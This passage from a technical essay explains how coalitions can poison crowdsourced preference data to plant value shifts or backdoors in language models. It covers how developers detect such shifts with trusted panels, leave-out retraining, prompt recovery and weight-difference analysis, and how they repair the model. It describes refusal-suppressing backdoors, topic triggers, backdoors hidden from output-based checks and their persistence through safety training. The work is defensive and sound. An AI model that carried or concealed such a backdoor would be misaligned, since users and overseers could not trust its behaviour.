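Every robust method has a breakdown point, the share of bad data beyond which it guarantees nothing. This share can be at most one half, because a coalition that supplies half the data can act exactly like an honest crowd with different preferences, and the data can't show which half is honest.

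The median's protection weakens well before a coalition controls 50% of the accounts. In the running example with identical honest contributors, a coalition can move the median by at most about 0.007 with 5% of the accounts, 0.06 with 30%, 0.11 with 40% and 0.23 with 49%. At 50%, there is no limit to how far it can move the median.

Whether a coalition passes the breakdown point depends on its share of the relevant data. A group with 12 of the 20 red-teamers on a specialist topic has passed it for that topic, even if the group contributes a tiny share of the whole dataset.

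Qiao and Valiant discuss two ways to learn even when most sources are malicious. An algorithm can return several answers, perhaps $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ of them, aiming for at least one to be close to the truth. Alternatively, the developer can use a small set of verified data. Experts could probably supply this for questions of fact, but people would disagree about whom to trust on a political question.

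### What honest minorities lose

Robust methods reduce an honest minority's influence just as they reduce a coalition's. Suppose 10% of contributors are blind and 80% of the time choose the answer that describes a page's layout in words, while everyone else is indifferent. The average rate of choosing that answer is 53%, but the median is about 51.6%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model tuned to the median would describe layouts in words in 65% of its answers, compared with 77% for a model tuned to the average.

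Solanki and colleagues cite evidence that differential privacy can also reduce accuracy for minority groups. They regard collective action as a legitimate way for users and workers to influence a company, so they consider it a drawback that such action needs a larger group under differential privacy.

A developer could instead train the model to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied contributor or group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that contributors can gain by misreporting under this method too, so a coalition might benefit by posing as a neglected minority.

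*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical problems, discusses whether developers should aim for an average of people's preferences, a separate result for each group or user, or a robust aggregate. If a developer wants the average, a median gives the wrong answer even when all the feedback is honest, because it leaves out part of what the minority wants.

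## Checking the trained model for a planted shift

Robust training limits what a coalition can do, but it doesn't reveal whether one poisoned the data. Inspecting the data may not reveal this either, because some effects, such as those of logit-linear selection and homeopathic learning, appear only after training on the whole dataset. A developer therefore also has to test the trained model.

### Comparing the model with a trusted panel

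The simplest check is to ask the model the same questions before and after tuning. The developer recruits a small panel of people whose identities it has verified. The panel approves a set of questions on contested subjects, each with two possible answers, and labels which side each answer favours. A program can then count how often each version of the model takes each side.

Suppose the model took one side 50% of the time before tuning, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 55%. The number of questions needed for each version is

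$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.45\right]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a rise to 65%, as in the running example, would take only about 170 questions. Asking both versions the same questions also reduces the number needed. If their answers differ on only 15% of the questions, about 470 are enough to detect the five-point rise.

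A rise alone doesn't indicate a coalition, because honest feedback is supposed to change the model. The developer also needs to know what the model's rate should be after training, so the panel members have to answer the questions themselves. If their own rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 people has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is too large to separate 50% from 55% reliably. That would take about 70 people, even if the developer knew the model's own rate exactly. A gap between the panel and the model could still mean that the panel doesn't represent the public.

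The check also depends on asking about the right subject. If a coalition moved the model from 50% to 100% on a subject that came up in 1% of the questions, the overall average would rise by half a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 157,000 questions. A few dozen questions on that subject would be enough, but the developer would have to think to ask about it. If the shift needs a secret trigger, ordinary questions won't reveal it, however many the developer asks.

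*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for indirect signs of poisoning in about 800 models with planted backdoors. On average, their accuracy on four general tests was within about 2.5% of that of models trained on the same data without the poison. However, scores on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which measures how well a model avoids common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals and rose in those with a backdoor that changed the tone of answers. An odd score could be a useful warning, but a developer would lack the matching clean model that made the shifts visible here.

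Open-ended questions can help reveal a planted shift that has no trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a Phantom Transfer bias about their favourite things, and a judge found something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse when the bias had a trigger.

### Retraining without some contributors

Once a developer has found a shift, retraining can help locate its source. The developer divides the contributors into blocks, trains one model without each block, and looks for the model in which the shift disappears. With 20 blocks, this takes 20 training runs plus a control run on all the data.

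The control is necessary because training is partly random. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a model retrained from a new random starting point, with no data removed, answered only about 86% of the facts selected using the first model. Repeated runs average out such differences but require more training. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with 50 repetitions, each using one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example left out. These 2,550 runs were practical because the model, GPT-2 small, and its training set were tiny. Five repetitions with 20 blocks would take 105 runs, which would be extremely expensive for a commercial chatbot.

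Random blocks are also poor at isolating a scattered coalition. In the running example, 20 random blocks of 250 accounts would each contain 12 or 13 coalition members on average. Removing one block takes out about the same proportion of honest accounts, so the coalition's share stays at about 5% and the model still chooses the attribute about 65% of the time. Removing a block with 20 members would lower this rate by less than half a percentage point. If all 250 members were in one block, removing it would bring the rate back to 50%.

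Blocks should therefore group accounts that may be linked, such as those sharing a supplier, sign-up date or payment address. Retraining can then test whether a suspicious group caused the shift, which evidence about its accounts can't establish.

The result can still mislead. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, leaving out the clean number lists would also have made the German answers disappear, so the test would have pointed to honest data. A developer could also remove too little by dropping only items that mention the affected subject. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* removed every document labelled as evidence for 50 facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. Other documents mattered too, including some that taught the form of the answer. Values may not behave like facts here, but removing whole accounts seems safer than picking out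 items by topic.

### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

The panel and retraining tests require a developer to know which behaviour to measure. SALVE, which Hu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, can suggest one. It searches for a written instruction that would make an untuned model behave as if it had been trained on the data.

The idea comes from datasets that a model wrote while following a hidden instruction, $s^\star$. If $L(s)$ is the average training loss when the model follows some other instruction $s$, then

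$$L(s) = L(s^\star) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,s^\star)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,s)\big).$$

The last term measures how differently the model answers under the two instructions and can't be negative. On average, no instruction therefore explains the data better than the original one. Trying every possible text is impossible, so SALVE takes a less direct route:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put a block of adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, where its standing instructions would normally go. Adjust the numbers until the model fits the training data as well as possible.
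2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions, so that it turns the soft prompt into words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. In each round, generate 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, score them on 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

On number lists from a teacher model that had been told to love an animal, SALVE's text named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also used soft prompts did so in 7, and searches that worked directly on words did so in none. SALVE also named the animal for some datasets that barely changed the models trained on them, so a positive result doesn't prove that the data would do harm.

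The test on preference pairs is closer to crowdsourced feedback. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times with each of five models on the pairs they had selected to teach sycophancy or misalignment. Another language model made ten attempts to predict from each recovered prompt how training would change behaviour, with five guesses per attempt. A prompt's score was the share of attempts in which at least one guess matched the real trait. Scores averaged 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for misalignment.

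Randomly chosen pairs gave mostly generic prompts, and all but one of these scored zero for both traits. The exception, an empty prompt, scored 0.4 for sycophancy, perhaps because sycophancy is an easy guess when there is no information.

Some of the recovered prompts were explicit, such as one describing an entity "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering". Others were useless or included invented details, such as strong views on carbohydrates in a sycophantic prompt. Results also depended on the model. For sycophancy, OLMo-3-7B averaged 1.00 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.30. A developer should therefore run the search several times, preferably on several models.

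SALVE did much worse, naming the animal in 22 of 108 runs, when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations instead of instructing it. In about a third of the runs, the search tried a text that named the animal but chose another that fitted the data better. One short text can't describe everything that training changes, so it tends to capture only the strongest effects.

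This limitation is serious when a coalition supplies 5% of the pairs in a pool, because the best-fitting text would probably describe the effect of the other 95%. When Hu and colleagues mixed unbiased number lists into their data, SALVE found the animal only at concentrations that still changed the trained model. That is encouraging, but they didn't dilute the preference pairs. They suggest splitting varied data into parts and finding a prompt for each. A developer could split the pool by supplier or by linked accounts, which would also show whose data produced a suspicious prompt.

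### Looking inside the model

Another way to look for an unknown shift is to compare the model's weights before and after tuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the old weights from the new ones and find the directions in which the change is strongest. They then translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If tuning has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

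The tests used versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. A topic, rather than a code word, triggered two of them. One model mentioned whales whenever the subject was classical music, and another wrote negatively about Elon Musk. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method's first ten words included one that named the backdoor.

Half of those settings used models trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, but hardly affected the best weight-based method. Other changes to the training hid backdoors from the weight-based methods. Either kind of evasion would be much harder for contributors to a shared pool, because they can't control how the developer trains the model.

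In other ways, crowd data would make the task harder. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a developer would have to notice it in long lists. Their training sets also concentrated on the backdoor, with the trigger in half of the 2,400 examples in one set, while ordinary preference tuning changes many things at once. Two apparent detections turned up in control models that had seen the same prompts with normal answers, so a suspicious word can reflect the subject of the tuning data and is not proof that anyone poisoned it.

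The same kind of weight comparison can help detect triggers after a model is released. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a prompt produces unusual activity along one of the changed directions. One of its test models refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, which an attacker had planted through RLHF. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with false alarms below 1%. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but it can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses it.

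A developer who knows which unwanted behaviour to look for can search for its trigger directly. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the candidate list themselves. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger from the model's gradients never found it. A developer who still has the contributors' prompts could at least take candidates from those.

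Such a search can't find a trigger that isn't a particular word. In one group of models, the backdoor was again a negative view of Musk, which appeared in 55% to 100% of answers about him, depending on the model. This resembles the shift in values a coalition might want, and a developer would have to suspect the target before testing for it.

### Repairing the model

The quickest response to a positive finding is to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This works if the earlier version predates the coalition's contributions, though the developer also loses any improvements made since.

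Removing the suspect data and retraining is slower but more selective. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.2-3B to misclassify texts that contained names such as James Bond. The triggers worked 90.29% of the time. Retraining on the same data without the poison lowered the rate to 22.56%, close to the model's ordinary error rate of about 20%. Retraining only certain layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights, lowered it to 26.81%, but only when they first reset those layers to their original values.

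They also knew exactly which examples to remove. A developer who knows only which accounts are suspicious would have to discard everything those accounts submitted, including any honest labels. If those accounts contributed to the reward model's data, the developer would also have to retrain the reward model, which could otherwise pass the shift on to the next version.

Further training on clean data is cheaper, but its results are mixed. Sivapiromrat and colleagues cite one earlier study in which it partly restored a poisoned model and another in which it failed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend on how relevant the clean data is to the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose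 relevant examples.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents*, in which models with a backdoor for writing insecure code kept it through reinforcement learning meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Training against prompts that provoke bad behaviour may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a backdoor that no longer shows up in tests may still be there.

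Removing parts of the network is no more dependable. Attention heads let a model relate words to one another. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of them, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were as hard to remove as the models' general abilities.

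When a shift in values has no trigger, the developer knows which subject needs more honest data, but adding that data reduces the shift slowly. In the running example, doubling the dataset with 100,000 new honest labels would lower the pooled rate from 51.5% to 50.75%. After retraining with $\beta = 0.1$, the model would still choose the coalition's attribute about 57% of the time, whereas removing the 250 accounts would bring it back to 50%.
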